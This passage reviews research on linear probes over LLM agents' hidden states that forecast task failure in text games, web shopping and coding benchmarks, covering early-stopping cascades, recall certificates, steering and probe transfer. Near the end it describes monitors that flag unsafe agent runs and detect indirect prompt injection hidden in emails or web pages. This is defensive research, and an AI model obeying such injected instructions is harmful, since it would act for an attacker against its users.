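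In TextCraft, the probes predicted failure at the first turn with an AUROC of 0.86 for one agent and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, one agent's probe rose from 0.591 at the first turn, not far above chance, to 0.896 at the third. The structure of the environments probably explains much of this difference. By the third turn, a shopping agent has normally seen search results and perhaps a product page, so its hidden state can reflect whether it is looking at a suitable product.

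Scores at later turns cover fewer runs because they exclude runs that have already ended. Many TextCraft runs finish within a few turns, especially those of Qwen3-1.7B, while WebShop runs last longer. After the sixth turn, only a minority of the TextCraft runs were still going and the AUROC fell back towards its first-turn level, so Ruan and colleagues placed no checks beyond that point.

### Comparison with cheap behavioural signals

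The baseline for the probe was a monitor that used only the agent's outward behaviour, namely the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, the length of its output, and words that indicate an error. In TextCraft this monitor became useful only at the third or fourth turn. There is little behaviour to judge after one turn, but by the third or fourth the agent may have tried an invalid command and received an error message.

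A stopping rule based on these behavioural signals saved less computation than one based on the probe. Even a behavioural check placed at its best turn saved less than a single probe check after the first turn. Ruan and colleagues also gave one classifier both the hidden state and the behavioural features, and it saved no more than the probe alone, within the noise. They concluded that the hidden state already contains the useful information in the behavioural features.

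That conclusion holds for the features they tried, which describe what the agent did but not its task. Recipe depth would have been an obvious addition in TextCraft. Ruan and colleagues also did not compare the probe with the agent's stated confidence. They preferred a signal that doesn't depend on self-reports, which tend to be too optimistic.

### How much recipe depth alone could predict

Results from another group give an idea of how well recipe depth would predict failure. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates by depth for many models on 100 TextCraft tasks. These rates imply the following counts for Qwen2.5-7B.

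| Recipe depth | Tasks | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| 2 | 41 | 17 | 24 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A forecaster that ignores the agent and uses the depth as its risk score has an AUROC of 0.84. The 42 successes and 58 failures form 2,436 pairs of one success and one failure. The failure has the greater depth in 1,776 pairs, and the two runs tie in 558. Counting each tie as half gives 2,055/2,436. The same calculation gives 0.79 to 0.83 for four other untuned open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

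So a number that anyone can work out from the opening message might do nearly as well as the first-turn probes, which scored 0.86 and 0.81. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups ran their agents under different conditions, though they probably used the same tasks. According to *The Lighthouse of Language* (2025), the test sets of AgentGym, a widely used collection of agent environments, contain 100 TextCraft tasks and 200 WebShop tasks, the same numbers as in the study by Ruan and colleagues.

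A within-task AUROC would show whether the probes detect more than depth. Ruan and colleagues ran each crafting task eight times and each shopping task four times, so they could have calculated one for every task with mixed outcomes. However, all the AUROCs in their main results and appendices are pooled across tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues later made the within-task comparison on coding tasks and found that early probes performed close to chance.

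The WebShop result is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because the probe improved so much between the first turn and the third, so something that happened during the run must have helped. The probe could still be detecting a property of the task. The shop's search engine is deterministic, so agents that type the same words see the same products, and a request whose obvious search terms return nothing suitable would go badly in most runs.

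### Choosing a threshold for one turn

Ruan and colleagues placed a gate after each of the first six turns. Each gate is a threshold on the probe's risk score, and the monitor stops any run whose score exceeds it. The sequence of gates is called a cascade.

Each gate has a target for success recall, such as 95%. The simplest way to reach it is to set the threshold at the score that 95% of the successful runs in a calibration set stay below. This meets the target only on average, because the calibration set is a sample. If its successful runs happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the gate will later stop too many runs that would have succeeded.

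Ruan and colleagues therefore used the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard way to find the lowest true rate still compatible with an observed count. Suppose a candidate threshold stops three of 100 successful calibration runs, for an observed recall of 97%. If the true recall were 92.4%, three or fewer of 100 runs would still be stopped 5% of the time, so the lower bound at 95% confidence is 92.4% and the threshold fails a 95% target. A threshold that stops one of the 100 has a lower bound of 95.3% and passes. The gate uses the most aggressive threshold that passes.

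This caution has a significant drawback. The table compares the two methods in TextCraft with a single gate after the first turn and a target of 95%. The figures are averages over 20 random splits of the data.

| Agent | Method | Success recall | Generated tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Simple percentile | 93.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Clopper–Pearson | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Simple percentile | 95.4% | 24.7% |
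| Qwen-2.5-7B | Clopper–Pearson | 97.7% | 17.4% |

For the Llama agent the simple method missed its target, and the safe method halved the savings.

### Recall across several gates

Users care about the share of successful runs that survive all the gates, which the recall at each gate doesn't determine. If six gates each spare 95% of the successful runs, the recall for the whole run is 95% when every gate stops the same 5%, 70% when each stops a different 5%, and 73.5% (0.95^6) when the gates make their mistakes independently. The recall of real gates falls somewhere in between, since a run that looks bad at turn two often still looks bad at turn three. Runs that finish early also never reach the later gates.

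One safe solution is to divide the permitted loss equally among the gates. A user who accepts a 10% loss could allow each of the six gates a sixth of that, about 1.7%, so the total could never exceed 10%. But this wastes most of the allowance when the gates stop the same runs, and it gives turns with a weak signal the same share as turns with a strong one.

Ruan and colleagues instead searched for the best way to divide the allowance. They considered 46,656 combinations, consistent with six possible settings at each of six turns. For each combination, they set the thresholds, ran the whole cascade on a validation set, and directly measured how many successful runs survived and how many tokens it saved. They chose the combination that saved the most tokens among those with enough recall. A combination can also switch a gate off, and at strict targets the search usually switched off the gates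 at turns five and six in TextCraft.

Picking the best of 46,656 candidates favours those that scored well on the validation set by chance. To compensate, the search required recall two percentage points above the user's target, so a 95% target meant at least 97% on the validation set. Two points is roughly the standard error of a 95% recall measured on 114 successful runs, √(0.95 × 0.05/114) ≈ 0.02.

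The margin was about the right size. In TextCraft with the two larger agents, recall was 0.8 to 3.0 points higher on the validation data than on the test data. Without the margin, average test recall at the 95% target fell to 94.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 94.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. These averages don't show how often an individual user would miss the target. In a separate set of 20 data divisions with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell below 95% in 10 divisions without the margin and in one with it. Across targets from 90% to 97%, at most 12 of the 20 divisions missed any given target without the margin, and at most four did with it.

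### The certificate on fresh data

The margin is only a rule of thumb. To get a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues freeze the chosen cascade and apply it to data they did not use to choose it. They then calculate one Clopper–Pearson lower bound on recall for the whole cascade. The number of candidates they tried does not affect the bound's validity, because they test only one on the new data.

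The size of the fresh sample limits what this test can prove. Suppose the cascade stops none of n successful runs, which is the best possible result. A cascade with true recall r would achieve this with probability r^n. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of r that makes this probability 0.05:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

For 114 successful runs, about the number in the validation sets of Ruan and colleagues, r is 0.974. No cascade can certify a higher value from that sample, even one that never stops a run. Solving for n gives ln 0.05/ln r, which is 298.1 for a 99% target, so a user would need 299 successful runs.

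These figures assume a perfect result, but a monitor that saves computation will usually stop some good runs. The last column of the table below shows how many of the 114 it could stop and still qualify for the certificate.

| Recall to certify | Successful runs needed if none is stopped | How many of 114 it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 5 |
| 95% | 59 | 1 |
| 97% | 99 | 0 |
| 98% | 149 | no certificate possible |
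| 99% | 299 | no certificate possible |

To certify 90% recall, then, the cascade must let at least 109 of the 114 successful runs (95.6%) continue. The guarantee requires a more cautious cascade than the margin does, and so saves less. When the data cannot support a target, the procedure stops no runs and saves nothing. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since users learn before deployment that the guarantee is unavailable. Little is lost at strict targets, since a single gate chosen with the margin rule saved only 1.5% to 5.5% at a 98% target.

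The calculation also assumes that the successful runs are independent, but runs of the same task are not. With eight attempts per task, 114 successes could come from as few as 15 crafting tasks. If the probe scores all attempts at a task similarly, the cascade will tend to stop them all or let them all continue, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The certificate would then be too optimistic about new tasks.

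### Savings in the two environments

Ruan and colleagues measured savings as the share of all generated tokens that the agent would no longer have to write. At a 90% recall target, their best savings were 60.2% in TextCraft, against 40.1% for the best single gate, and 54.9% in WebShop. At a 95% target, the best savings fell to 45.0% in TextCraft and 41.5% in WebShop.

The cascade beat the best single gate in all six combinations of model and environment, saving 1.5 to 8.8 times as much at the 90% target. The 60.2% result had the smallest ratio, 1.5. The larger ratios come from combinations where a single gate saved very little. Even if the cascade had saved 60% where the ratio was 8.8, the single gate would have saved less than 7%. Average recall was within one standard deviation of the target in all 24 settings (four recall targets for each combination). This is a fairly lenient test, because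 the standard deviation can be several points and the 20 data splits all reuse the same 800 runs.

Savings shrink quickly as the target rises. With Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the cascade saved an average of 16.7% at a 97% target, and savings varied by more than ten points between data splits. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, it saved 17.2%, so the probe's linearity was not limiting the savings. The network met the target in all 20 splits and the linear probe in 17, which is only weak evidence that the network is more reliable.

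A monitor can meet a recall target for all successful runs together while stopping every success on the hardest tasks. In the results of Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 27 tasks of depth 1, 15 of depth 2 and three of depth 3. A monitor that stopped every attempt at depth 3 or 4 would keep 42 of the 45 successes, a recall of 93%, and would meet a 90% target, but the agent would never solve a task at those depths. If the first-turn probes mostly track difficulty, the successes lost in TextCraft will also be mostly on hard tasks, which may be the ones a user values most.

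### A harder test in ALFWorld

Ruan and colleagues also tried the procedure in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated house, such as putting a clean mug on a desk. They used 120 tasks from six families and recorded 477 runs each for Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250, and Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in 106.

| Agent | Target recall | Achieved recall | Saved by cascade | Saved by single gate |
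|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90% | 89.1% | 19.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95% | 94.3% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97% | 96.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The larger agent's savings were about a third of the best TextCraft figure, and its average recall was slightly below every target. The smaller agent saved only 4.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so it probably saved nothing on some data splits.

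The smaller agent failed in 78% of its runs, which left more computation to save, but the method sets its thresholds from successful runs. Ruan and colleagues had only 106 of these to divide between calibration, validation and testing, and with a few dozen runs a Clopper–Pearson bound lets the gates stop hardly any that would have succeeded. The achieved recall of 96% against a target of 90% fits this explanation, because it shows that the gates were far more cautious than the user had asked them to be. Llama-3.2-3B was even weaker, solving 10 of 68 tasks in a pilot although Ruan and colleagues had picked tasks known to be solvable, and they left it out of the test. The method therefore helps least with very weak agents, although they waste the most computation.

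Early stopping also saves little when an agent rarely fails, unless the failed runs are extremely long. In tests by Xi and colleagues, two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 93 and 94 of the 100 TextCraft tasks, respectively.

### Conditions for using the monitor

Ruan and colleagues tested each probe and threshold in the environment where they had fitted it. The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs, and a new type of task can break this condition without any visible sign. Ruan and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a small labelled sample from the new setting, which they expect to take little effort. They did not test the monitor in a new setting without recalibrating it.

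They also did not measure delays. Like Yeats and colleagues, they obtained the hidden states by running the recorded text through the models again afterward. A live monitor would need no additional computation by the model, which already produces the last token's hidden state, but it would need serving software that exposes the middle layers. Generating fewer tokens may also not reduce the bill proportionally, because the savings depend on how the software groups requests, what it costs to read the input, and whether anyone uses the capacity that a stopped run frees.

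The labelled runs have a price too, and Ruan and colleagues give a formula for when the monitor pays for itself. The number of runs needed is

N = C_data/(s·C − C_mon)

where C_data is the one-time cost of collecting the data and fitting the probes, C is the average cost of a run, s is the share saved and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one run. Suppose monitoring costs nothing and the only expense is the 800 training runs, each at the average cost. At savings of 45%, the monitor breaks even after 800/0.45, or about 1,800 further runs. With the larger ALFWorld agent at a 95% target, 477 training runs and savings of 10.7% put the break-even point at about 4,500. A certificate costs extra: the 299 successes for a 99% target would take the smaller ALFWorld agent, which succeeds 22% of the time, about 1,350 fresh runs.

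Ruan and colleagues did not test what to do after the monitor stops a run, though they suggest spending the saved tokens on new attempts at the same task. In replayed coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved more tasks by choosing which ones to attempt than by stopping runs early.

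## Testing probes on new tasks and new models in household and science simulations

Ruan and colleagues fitted and tested each monitor in the same environment, so their results don't show whether a probe works on tasks or models it wasn't trained on. Two other groups tested this with agents in simulated households and laboratories. Both found a strong signal, though it weakened on most of the new data.

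### Three turns ahead in a household game

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, observes that agents often fail because they lose track of their goal. Its agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did household chores in the text game ALFWorld. A linear probe on the agent's hidden states predicted failure three turns in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. Other probes identified the agent's current task from the hidden states with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible tasks) of 83.4%. If these are ALFWorld's six types of chore, guessing would give about 17%.

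The meaning of the 0.989 depends on what counts as a failure. A run in ALFWorld ends when the agent completes the chore or reaches a limit on the number of turns, so a failed run would naturally be one that reached the limit. "Three turns in advance" could mean three turns before the end of such a run, or three turns before a particular bad action, such as trying to open a drawer that doesn't exist.

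Counting back from the end of a run would make the forecast much easier. Suppose failing runs last until a 30-turn limit and successful runs finish between turns 8 and 20. Three turns before the end, every failing run is at turn 27 and every successful run is between turns 5 and 17, so the turn number alone would give an AUROC of 1.0. Counting back from a bad action avoids this problem, but the score then depends on which turns of the successful runs serve as the comparison. A live monitor could not use either method, because the right turn can be found only after the run has ended.

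*Goal-Drift Probes* reports four controls:

- A behavioural baseline predicts failure from the agent's outward behaviour. The probe did far better, so its signal goes beyond the visible symptoms that the baseline covers.
- A random projection replaces the trained weights with random ones. Its much lower score shows that the direction matters.
- Training on shuffled labels also gave a far lower score.
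- The last control removes the turn number from the hidden states. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer.

The last control only partly solves the problem in the 30-turn example. The usual method fits a straight line that predicts each number in the hidden state from the turn number, then subtracts that line. If one of the numbers grows with the square of the turn number, the subtraction leaves a U-shaped curve, which a probe could still use to tell middle turns from late ones.

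Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, used a stricter baseline in the same game, with Llama-3.1-70B. They predicted how strongly the agent's hidden state still depended on a plan it had written earlier. A baseline that used only the number of turns since the plan, and the square of that number, explained 57.5% of the variation on new tasks, while a probe on the hidden state explained 84.7%. Elapsed time can therefore account for much of a probe's apparent accuracy, but in this case the hidden state contained a good deal of additional information.

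A simpler remedy is to compare runs at the same turn, as Ruan and colleagues did. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut off every coding run after turn 1, 3, 5 or 10, and also compared their probes with a baseline that used only text length and the number of turns.

Ruan and colleagues' ALFWorld result is another reason to think that the 0.989 was measured late in the run. Nearly half the runs of their larger agent, a similar Qwen model, failed. If they could have ranked runs almost perfectly within the first six turns, they could have stopped most of those failing runs early, but they saved only about a fifth of the tokens. Their cautious thresholds also limited the savings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

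None of the four controls rules out task difficulty as an explanation for the probe's score. A probe that only recognized hard chores would also beat random weights and shuffled labels, and it would still score well without turn numbers. Only an AUROC computed within each task would rule this out.

### Results on new data

The tests on new data cover four kinds of change.

| What was new | AUROC | Type of test |
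|---|---|---|
| Types of chore | 0.99 on average | Transfer |
| Two collections of runs with new random seeds | 0.88 to 0.91 | Transfer |
| A separate ALFWorld split, about 970 runs | 0.88 to 0.90 | Transfer |
| The model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 0.97 to 0.98 | Replication |

The probe was tested on new types of chore, so its predictions cannot come just from having learned which types the agent usually fails. They could still reflect difficulty, because some chores of a type can be harder than others, for example when one room has more places to search.

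The probe ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly on unfamiliar chores, but 9% to 12% on new runs with different random seeds. This is odd, because new seeds should be the easier test. A likely explanation is that the unfamiliar chores came from the original collection of runs and shared some feature of it that the later collections lacked. Any choices made on that collection, such as the best layer, would also have favoured it. The scores of around 0.9 on the new runs are therefore the better guide to how the probe would do in use, and they are still good.

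The Llama result must be a replication with a newly trained probe, because a Qwen2.5-7B probe has 3,584 weights and cannot score Llama-3-8B hidden states, which have 4,096 numbers, without some conversion. The score is close to the original 0.989, which suggests that the Llama probe's training and test runs came from the same collection.

*Goal-Drift Probes* also compares the hidden-state directions for different ways of failing. The cosine between any two directions was at least 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Random directions in a space of this size have cosines very close to 0. The paper interprets this similarity as a single "about-to-fail" direction. However, the directions could also be similar because they all track how late it is in the run or how hard the chore is.

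### Labelling single turns by the chance of success

A failed run may contain many good turns, so labelling every turn a failure gives the probe misleading examples. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each turn separately. They used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out school experiments such as testing whether an object conducts electricity. Their agent was Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, which they first trained on expert runs.

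To score a turn, they let the agent continue from that point several times and averaged the final rewards:

r_t = (1/N) · (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

Here r_t is the reward for turn t, N is the number of continuations, and R_i is the final reward of continuation i. In ALFWorld, the agent receives the final reward only for completing the chore, so r_t estimates the chance of success from that point. In ScienceWorld, the final reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on how many sub-goals the agent achieved.

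They then turned these rewards into labels with conformal prediction, which compares a new value with a calibration set of known examples. Each turn gets a p-value for success, p_s, which is roughly the share of successful calibration turns with an equal or lower reward, and a p-value for failure, p_f, which is roughly the share of failing calibration turns with an equal or higher reward. A turn counts as a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and as a failure if p_f is at least 0.1 and p_s is below 0.1.

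Suppose the calibration set has 99 successful and 99 failing turns, and a new turn has a reward of 0.8. If 40 of the successful turns have rewards of 0.8 or less, p_s = (40 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.41. If three of the failing turns have rewards of 0.8 or more, p_f = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so the turn is labeled a success. A turn with a reward of 0.5 might have a p_s of 0.15 and a p_f of 0.20, and would get no label.

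This procedure limits the chance of labelling a successful turn as a failure to 10%, and does the same for the opposite mistake. The guarantee covers only the labels, not the probe's predictions. It also assumes that someone sorted the calibration turns correctly and that new turns resemble them, which is doubtful for unfamiliar tasks. Leaving out the ambiguous turns makes the probe's task easier than a live monitor's, which would have to score those turns too.

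Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for every turn and layer, so no probe could use the turn number. The table gives the range of accuracies over the four layers they report (8, 16, 24 and 32). It omits turn 1 because the agent always answers "OK" to its instructions. "Unfamiliar" tasks are ones that were not part of the agent's own training.

| Turn | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | ALFWorld |
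|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 93–100% | 92% | 85–90% |
| 4 | 100% | 93–100% | 60–75% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 65–85% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 60–80% |
| 7 | 83–92% | 73–80% | 60–80% |
| 8 | 91–100% | 75% | 75–90% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% | 70–80% |
| 10 | 100% | 50–100% | 75% |

The unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks tested whether the probes transfer, and the probes lost accuracy on them after turn 6. The ALFWorld experiment is a replication with a newly trained agent and new probes. Kaur and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower in ALFWorld because it rewards the agent only for finishing a chore, so the labels contain less information about each turn.

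The accuracies are very imprecise. All 36 ALFWorld figures behind the table are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each test set had 20 turns. An accuracy of 75% measured on 20 examples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so most of the differences between layers and turns could be due to chance. The ScienceWorld figures also seem to come from small test sets, although there were 360 familiar and 165 unfamiliar tasks.

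In at least one case the probe may have detected nothing. Kaur and colleagues report F1 scores, which equal 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of positive examples the probe identified correctly and E is its number of errors. The F1 scores for familiar and unfamiliar tasks appear to be swapped. Some of those listed for familiar tasks are below 1 where the accuracy is 100%, which is impossible, and swapping them back makes them match the accuracies on unfamiliar tasks at every turn and layer. At turn 8, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is 75% and the corrected F1 is 0.86. These two scores require T to be three quarters of the examples, so all the correct predictions were positive, and a rule that labeled every turn positive could have scored exactly as well.

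The perfect scores at turn 2 are also suspicious. The agent has done almost nothing by then, so the probe is probably separating success from failure by identifying the task, unless nearly all the labels at that turn were the same.

### Steering towards success

If a direction in the hidden state represents success, adding it to the hidden state, which is called steering, might help the agent succeed. Kaur and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between successful and failing runs in ScienceWorld and added a small multiple of it once, at turn 3, where the two kinds of run began to diverge. Accuracy rose by 1.1%. On 360 tasks, a gain of 1.1 percentage points would be about four tasks. Other methods gained more on the same tests, from 2.8% for generating several attempts and keeping the best to 6.8% for further training on preferred and rejected answers, but they required much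 more computation. Without a comparison with a random direction, a gain this small is weak evidence that the direction is related to success.

A weak steering effect doesn't show that the probe is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared many directions for the same concept in three models. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best for detection changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the averages of true and false examples did, at equal disruption to unrelated text. That difference was a worse detector. Success at detecting a property is therefore weak evidence of success at changing it, and vice versa.

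### Why a probe does not fit another model

A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when their hidden states have the same length. For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. If model A's first number is high when the agent is stuck, a probe with weights (1, 0) detects this. If model B represents the same information in its second number, its hidden state when the agent is stuck is (0, 1). Model A's probe then outputs 1·0 + 0·1 = 0 and misses that the agent is stuck.

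Training does not make different models order their hidden-state dimensions in the same way. Rotating all of a model's hidden states and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match would leave its output almost unchanged, but the probe's weights would need the same rotation.

One solution is to learn a translation. Sadeghi and Becker gave two models the same 12,800 neutral texts and used linear regression to predict one model's hidden states from the other's. Suppose model A has a probe w_A and we want to use it on model B. The map from B to A gives h_A ≈ M·h_B + c, so the probe's score becomes

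w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(M·h_B + c) = (Mᵀw_A)·h_B + constant

The new probe for model B is therefore Mᵀw_A, where Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns exchanged. Computing it requires no labelled examples from B. In all 12 tests of truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the margin by which B's own probe beat chance. If B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a translated probe that kept 85% of that margin would score about 0.90.

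*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) also transfers a probe for false answers from one model to another. Its learned map combines several layers of one model to reconstruct each layer of the other, which worked better than pairing layers at the same relative depth. *PRISM* (2026) fits a linear map between smaller and larger tool-calling models, but uses it to change their behaviour, not to predict errors. All these methods need the hidden states of both models, at least while fitting the map. The transferred probes classified short texts and answers, so it is unknown whether a failure probe would still work after transfer on a long agent run.

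### A common format is not a common meaning

Dardini and Calegari (2026), in *ACTMAP*, convert different models' hidden states to a standard size. They tested the method on single answers to questions, mathematics problems and requests for summaries. ActMap records the hidden states for every layer and every word of the answer. It reduces each hidden state to 128 numbers by averaging neighbouring ones, the layers to 32 rows, and the words to 12 statistics such as the average and the trend. A classifier trained on one model will therefore run on another, though it may not predict accurately there.

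| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and dataset | Same model and dataset | 0.825 |
| Trivia questions | Another set of factual questions, same model | 0.837 |
| Factual questions | School mathematics, same model | 0.617 |
| Factual questions | Summaries, same model | 0.512 |
| Two models | A third model | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 0.517 |

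The classifier ran on the other models but did no better than chance, even between two sizes of the same model family. The larger Qwen model contained a signal, since a classifier trained on its own answers reached 0.868 on the three datasets with short answers. Averaging neighbouring numbers produces blocks of the same size in each model, but the seventh block of one model has no particular relation to the seventh block of another. The drop between factual questions and summaries also shows that a classifier may not transfer to new tasks even within one model.

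### Reading one agent's run with another model

A monitor can avoid incompatible hidden states by using one fixed model as an observer. The monitor gives the observer the text of another agent's run and applies the probe to the observer's hidden states. It doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so it could monitor agents whose weights are private.

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an agent's run will turn out to be unsafe. An observer model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, reads the run one turn at a time, and a small recurrent network combines its hidden states into a running summary of earlier turns. On ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe runs with tools, the Qwen version scored 82.2 at telling the two apart from partial transcripts. Chance is 50, and the best competing method scored 62.9. The Qwen version detected 94% of the unsafe runs from full transcripts,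 but flagged only 47.5% of them before the end. When trained on ATBench and applied unchanged to another benchmark, it still caught most unsafe runs, but on partial transcripts it separated safe from unsafe runs less well than a version trained on that benchmark.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, compared an observer model's probe more directly with the agents' own. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A linear probe on each of eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, detected whether the latest tool result contained such an attack, with AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on new combinations of tasks, attacks and agent instructions. When Qwen3-8B was given the other models' runs, its existing probe did about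 as well as each agent's own probe.

None of TRACES, the prompt-injection study and ActMap measures whether an agent fails at its task. TRACES predicts unsafe behaviour, Dong and colleagues detect an attack in the text, and ActMap scores single answers. The difference matters most for the prompt-injection result, because the injected instructions are in the text and any capable model that processes it has all the information needed to detect them. Whether an agent will finish a chore also depends on what that agent can do, and the early turns of a run may give an observer little sign of this. An observer's probe is also in effect a text classifier, so it loses the main advantage of using the agent's hidden states, which is that they may contain information that its output doesn't show.

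Work with a similar method has so far analyzed runs only after they failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains linear probes on a model that processes the transcripts of failed runs, to find the step that caused the failure. The probe scores every step and always picks the highest, so it cannot be used to predict whether a run will fail.

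## Forecasting test results in coding agents

A programming agent's work can be tested after every edit, whereas a household agent is judged only once, at the end of its run. Silva and colleagues labelled their 22,714 runs using tests after each edit. Their probes forecast results about 25 turns ahead, compared with three in *Goal-Drift Probes*. The researchers call this distance the agent's "latent programming horizon". But a program often stays unchanged for 25 turns, so a probe could make a correct forecast by detecting only the code's current state.

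### Two models and two sets of bugs

The agents used two open models, Poolside's Laguna-XS.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Laguna uses 3 billion of its 33 billion (Poolside, 2026), and the Qwen model is about as large. Each model ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple program that gives it little more than a command line, for at most 100 turns per run.

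The tasks come from two benchmarks based on real software projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a problem and must change the project's code to pass tests the agent never sees. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from Python projects. SWE-bench Pro is harder and covers several programming languages. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that each model attempted every Verified task ten times, so 10,000 of the runs come from that benchmark.

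Silva and colleagues recorded the hidden state of every fifth token at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, which gives about 7,200 positions per layer for the median run of 36,000 tokens. These positions are far from independent, because the median run has only two edits and its positions therefore share at most three versions of the program. The precision of the scores depends on the number of runs and tasks, which is much smaller than the number of recorded tokens.

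### Four properties of a program

The probes estimate what Silva and colleagues call well-formedness (whether the code has valid syntax), full correctness (whether it passes all the tests), partial correctness (whether it fails fewer tests than at the start) and regression (whether it breaks a test that used to pass).

Each token's labels reflect the state of the program after the latest edit. Suppose three tests fail at the start. At turn 12 the agent fixes two of them but breaks another that had been passing, and at turn 20 it fixes the remaining failures. The labels therefore show three failing tests before the turn 12 edit, two between the edits, and none after the turn 20 edit.

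| Turns | Parses | Passes all tests | Fails fewer tests | Breaks a working test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit at turn 12 | yes | no | no | no |
| From turn 12 until the edit at turn 20 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| From turn 20 to the end | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the run lasts 60 turns, all tokens of the last 40 turns have the same labels, whatever the agent is doing in them.

### Detecting the state of the present program

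Silva and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each property, layer, model and benchmark. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Passes all tests | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
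| Breaks a working test | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

The probes scored about 0.10 higher on Qwen than on Laguna for the two correctness properties on both benchmarks. With shuffled labels, every score was between 0.500 and 0.507.

The probe's result for parsing on Verified was weak because both models almost always write valid Python, which left very few broken programs to train on. The same imbalance can make a useless forecast look good on another measure, the Brier score, where 0 is perfect. If 99% of programs parse, always predicting a 99% chance of parsing gives a score of 0.0099.

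The probe scored much higher on Pro, where parsing fails more often, but probably without checking the code. With Laguna, it scored 0.760 at the first layer and 0.779 at the best one. A model has done little processing after one layer, so most of this signal must come from surface features of the text. One likely feature is the programming language, since a probe that recognized the languages in which the agent makes more syntax errors would score well.

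The correctness properties behave differently. The AUROC for passing all tests was 0.59 to 0.66 at the first layer, 0.73 to 0.83 at the best layer (21 or 31), and 0.65 to 0.78 at the last. The middle layers improve on the first by 0.14 to 0.18, so this signal depends on more than individual words.

The score may still depend on something visible in the transcript. The agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, but it can run the project's existing tests and write its own. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the program after every turn for five models, including Laguna, and tested each version afterward. On Verified, 59% of Laguna's turns after its first correct version went to checks such as running tests. Many of the hidden states that Silva and colleagues labelled "correct" must therefore follow a printout of passing tests. A classifier given only the transcript could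 show how much of the score comes from such printouts, which shuffling the labels cannot do.

### Transfer from one benchmark to the other

Silva and colleagues then tested each probe on the other benchmark, which involved new projects and, in one of the two directions, new programming languages.

| Property | Laguna, Verified to Pro | Laguna, Pro to Verified | Qwen, Verified to Pro | Qwen, Pro to Verified |
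|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.532 | 0.553 | 0.564 | 0.531 |
| Passes all tests | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.767 | 0.781 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.648 | 0.615 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Breaks a working test | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

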